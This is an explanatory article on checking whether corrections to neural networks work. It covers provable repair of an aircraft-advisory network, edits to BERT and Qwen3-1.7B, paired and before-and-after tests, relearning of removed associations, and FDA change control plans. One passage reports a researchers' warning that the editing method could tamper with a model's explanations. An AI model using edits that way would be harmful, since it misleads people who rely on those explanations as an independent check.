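The eighth requirement covers a five-dimensional region, but the software for finding folds could handle only two dimensions in a network of this size. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore repaired ten random two-dimensional slices that contained violations. They then tested the repaired network on 5,466 violations outside those slices and 5,466 points that the original network had got right. The table compares the result with ordinary fine-tuning.

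| | Provable repair | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Violations remaining, out of 5,466 | 290 | 216 |
| Correct answers lost, out of 5,466 | 0 | 650 |
| Time | 21 seconds | 78 minutes, unfinished |

The proof covers every point on the ten slices but none outside them, where the 290 remaining violations lie. A two-dimensional slice has no volume in a five-dimensional space, so an aircraft would almost never be in a situation that lies exactly on one. Safety in flight would therefore depend on how well the repair generalises beyond the slices.

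The same test was run on a gentler form of fine-tuning, which changed one layer and stopped early. When applied to either of the last two layers, it fixed all 5,466 violations and lost less than 1% of the correct answers. But on a sample of points from the repaired slices, the fine-tuned networks made 10 to 50 mistakes, while the original made three.

Provable repair can also have side effects. The researchers corrected an image classifier on 752 photographs that such classifiers often get wrong. This lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points, while fine-tuning lowered it by 13.4 to 15.4 points.

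### Proofs for larger networks

*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) describes a program that repairs whole regions without finding the folds. The program calculates limits that the output can't exceed anywhere in the region, then chooses weights that keep those limits within the permitted range. For example, if a layer multiplies an input between 1 and 2 by a weight w, the result can't exceed the larger of w and 2w. To keep it at or below 3, the program would lower a weight of 2 to 1.5. Over many layers, the calculated limits become wider than the true range, so the program can miss a possible repair, but any repair it finds is valid.

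The method succeeded on all 423 test problems that involved a single broken requirement, taking at most 45 seconds each. The researchers couldn't measure how these repairs affected accuracy because the problems came without suitable data, but they did measure this effect in tests on larger networks, including the language model BERT.

| Network | Inputs to secure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
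|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, 17.2 million weights | 50 images | 79.24% | 75.25% |
| TinyImageNet classifier, 51.9 million weights | 50 images | 28.85% | 28.16% |
| BERT, 12 layers | 66 sentences | 84.07% | 83.52% |

The regions in these tests are tiny. For CIFAR-10, each one contains the versions of an image in which no pixel changes by more than half of one brightness step, on a scale of 255 steps. Before the edit, BERT provably met the requirement for 60 of the 66 sentences.

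A guarantee also depends on the proof being correct. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) presented a rival method that worked on regions with 784 dimensions. According to Tao and Thakur, later work from their own research group showed that the method is neither sound nor complete, so it can produce faulty repairs and miss valid ones.

The largest network in these studies is Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with about 1.7 billion weights. In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao and Thakur (2025) edited it and a smaller Llama model. They required each word in 100 sentences to be as important to the edited model's answer as it was to a larger model's, within a small tolerance. Both edits fully met this requirement. Accuracy on other sentences rose from 85.9% to 88.2% for Qwen, but only from 60.6% to 60.7% for Llama. An edit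 can therefore produce the desired explanations without making a model noticeably more accurate elsewhere. Tao and Thakur warn that someone could use the method to tamper with a network's explanations, which would mislead anyone using them as an independent check.

### Whether the requirement is right

A proof doesn't show that the requirement is right. The aircraft requirement permits either of two advisories, but a linear programme can't express "either". At each corner point, Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore required whichever of the two the faulty network already favoured. Any network that meets this stricter requirement also meets the original. They could repair only the last layer, and they proved that no repair to the other layers could meet the stricter requirement. A repair to those layers might still meet the original one.

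*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a different requirement, that the network's advice be consistent with the lookup table it replaces. A verification tool divides the possible situations into boxes and checks each one. In an earlier study, two versions of the network agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%, so the system also kept small extracts from the table. A network that matches the table would reproduce any mistakes in it, but a network that meets all ten written requirements could still give bad advice in situations those requirements don't cover.

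In an additive model, the proof can be trivial. If no pair terms involve asthma, the asthma term shows whether asthma lowers the score. But this proof would be equally valid for the insurer, for whom that edit is wrong. Tao and Thakur also acknowledge that some requirements are hard to write formally, such as what makes a chatbot safe. People have to rely on tests for most corrections to medical and language models.

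### Testing on data from another source

Data from another source can reveal damage that a test of the correction itself would miss. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, repaired language models that had learned from film reviews to judge whether a text is positive or negative. Small changes in wording could fool these models. The repair raised one model's accuracy on new sentences with such changes from 22.3% to 69.0%. But the repaired model misclassified 172 of 2,000 Yelp business reviews that it had classified correctly just before the repair.

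This test could only reveal losses, because the researchers had excluded reviews the model got wrong. It also didn't show how the repair affected ordinary film reviews.

Data from a second source can have the same fault as the original data. If another hospital treats asthma patients just as quickly, its records will make the correction look wrong, because they don't include asthma patients who went without fast treatment.

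Small samples are another problem, as in the Alzheimer's study. Patients and equipment also differ between sites, so it helps to run the edited and unedited models on the same new patients. Any difference between their results then comes from the edit.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

A more direct test uses two versions of each input that differ only in the disputed feature. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a network so that it provably classified 100 handwritten digits correctly at every density of artificial fog, from none to full. They then tested it on 10,000 other digits, each with and without fog. The table shows the results for repairs to two different layers and for the better of two fine-tuning settings.

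| Network | Clear digits | Foggy digits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.5% | 19.5% | 77.0 points |
| Repaired in layer 2 | 94.1% | 62.4% | 31.7 points |
| Repaired in layer 3 | 90.6% | 65.5% | 25.1 points |
| Fine-tuned | 93.3% | 79.5% | 13.8 points |

Fine-tuning did best on foggy digits here, although the other setting lowered accuracy on clear digits by 31.4 points. The proof guarantees the right label for the 100 repaired digits, but it doesn't make the network more accurate on other digits.

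The gap between accuracy with and without fog can shrink because the network gets worse on clear digits. The gap is 6.6 points smaller for layer 3 than for layer 2, but 3.5 of those points come from lower accuracy without fog. Changes can also cancel out in the gap, as when the network recognises one digit only without fog and another only with it. Counting the pairs of clear and foggy images in which the network's answer changes avoids both problems.

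As Yang and colleagues point out, a misleading feature can lead to the right answer, in which case even that count can miss the spurious association. Removing the tag from a horse picture may lower the model's confidence without changing its answer. The test should therefore also compare confidence.

A paired test also misses substitutes for the disputed feature. If a model relies on wheezing instead of asthma, deleting asthma from a patient's record won't change the prediction, so the model will pass the test. Deleting both would catch this, but might also remove information the model should use.

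### Comparing the model before and after

Someone can look for unintended changes by running the old and new models on the same inputs and listing every difference in their predictions. Comparing only their accuracy misses many of these differences. For example, the edits to the earthquake model changed the prediction at 165 sites, but the change in accuracy reflects only the net loss of 53 correct predictions.

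This comparison doesn't need correct labels, so a hospital could run it on many records whose outcomes are not yet known. But someone still has to judge which changes were intended, and a long list of changes is hard to read.

GAM Changer makes this easier by comparing affected patients with everyone else. Wang and colleagues express the difference in each feature as a distance and list the largest distances first. Suppose half of all patients are women, but 80% of those affected are. The shares of women and men each differ by 0.3, so the distance is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42. If half of the affected patients were women too, the distance would be 0.

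This method can only find differences in recorded features. If an edit mostly affects people who live far from a hospital and the records don't include distance, the method won't show that. It also compares the models only on the inputs someone ran. If those inputs include no patients with a particular rare disease, the new model could make very different predictions for such patients without anyone noticing.

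### Whether the old association returns

A correction can also disappear when developers train the model again. A proof applies only to the exact weights it was made for, so developers would have to repeat the proof after every update, even if they trained on correct answers. In the aircraft study, fine-tuning the original network increased its mistakes on the sampled repair points from three to 181.

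Developers can test for this by training the corrected model further and measuring the association again. In the study of professions and gender, further training on the biased biographies didn't bring the association back. But the features the researchers had switched off stayed off throughout, so the result doesn't show what would happen if someone switched them back on.

The training data determine what such a test shows. If the association still improves predictions on the new data, a model may learn it again even after a perfect edit. Suppose an editor has set the weight on a hospital tag to 0, but training moves it towards 2, closing a fifth of the gap each round. After five rounds, the weight will be 2 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or about 1.34. The hospital would have to fix its data or repeat the edit, even though the first edit may have removed the association completely.

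Developers can test whether an association survived in a hidden form by training the corrected network further on data in which the tag carries no information. If the network starts relying on the tag again, it can't have learned to do so from that data, so something probably remained from before the edit. They can also train the corrected network on the biased data and compare it with a network that never learned the association. If the corrected network learns the association much faster, this also suggests that the edit left something behind. Both tests can miss an association that would return only after longer training or with different data.

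### Why specificity is the hardest to establish

An editor can name the case they want to change and list some related ones, but specificity concerns all the other cases, which nobody can list in full.

Hsu and colleagues tried to protect a model's other behaviour with a list of examples whose labels had to stay the same. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, they protected 200 examples. One repaired model labelled all 200 correctly but mislabelled 81 of 500 other examples that it had labelled correctly just before the repair. Without any protected examples, accuracy on the others fell to near zero. A longer list protected more of the model's other answers but made the repair less effective on new misleading sentences.

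Sotoudeh and Thakur take another approach, changing the weights as little as possible. But a small change in the weights isn't necessarily a small change in behaviour. In the fog test, the smallest repair to layer 2 lowered accuracy on clear digits by 2.4 points, and the smallest repair to layer 3 lowered it by 5.9. The researchers needed test images to find this difference.

The aircraft repair lost none of the 5,466 correct answers tested, but it could still lose others. If the tested points were independent random samples, the true share of lost answers could be as high as 0.055%, or about one in 1,800, at 95% confidence. The points came from a limited number of slices, so the real uncertainty is greater. The estimate also applies only to situations like those sampled.

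It isn't always clear which answers should stay the same, either. Suppose an edit to the asthma term also raised the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease. This would be a success for generality if the editor wanted to remove the effect of fast treatment wherever it appears, but a failure of specificity if they had evidence only about asthma. Ripple tests on language models raise the same question. Even in an additive model, where anyone can calculate exactly which predictions an edit changed, someone has to decide which ones should have changed.

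### Change control plans for medical devices

A regulator can require a manufacturer to choose its tests before it changes a model. In the United States, makers of medical devices that use AI can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe

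- the modifications the manufacturer intends to make,
- how it will develop, validate and implement them, and
- what effects they are likely to have.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device's marketing submission. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates the current version of the guidance to 18 August 2025. It replaced a version from December 2024. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that the December version had broadened the title from machine learning to AI in general.

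Manufacturers do most of the work before a modification, when they have to specify the change and its tests. Afterwards, they have to show that the new version passed those tests. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also covers labelling and quality-system duties, and explains when a change still requires a new submission.

A manual edit could fit such a plan if the manufacturer described it in advance. For example, the plan might allow a physician to flatten part of a risk curve if that part is based on fewer than 50 patients and contradicts a named clinical guideline. The edit to the sepsis model's blood pressure curve might qualify, since only 19 children had readings in the most extreme range. An unexpected pattern like the one for asthma is harder to plan for, because the manufacturer would have to describe the correction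 before anyone had seen the fault. If the plan didn't cover an edit, the manufacturer would have to work out whether the edit required a new submission.

GAM Changer's edit history would provide some of the necessary records, but the accuracy figures the physician saw while editing the sepsis model came from 5,000 randomly chosen training examples. A plan should require a test on separate patients, with a pass mark set before the edit. Overall accuracy would be a poor pass mark for an override, because a good correction can lower accuracy on held-out data. The plan could instead set limits for the affected patients and for everyone else, and add a paired test of the disputed feature.

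The manufacturer also has to assess the modification's effects, including its specificity. It can calculate how much an edit to an additive model would change the score for any combination of inputs. If the model is a neural network and there is no proof of what the edit does, the manufacturer can report only on the patients and situations that someone thought to test.
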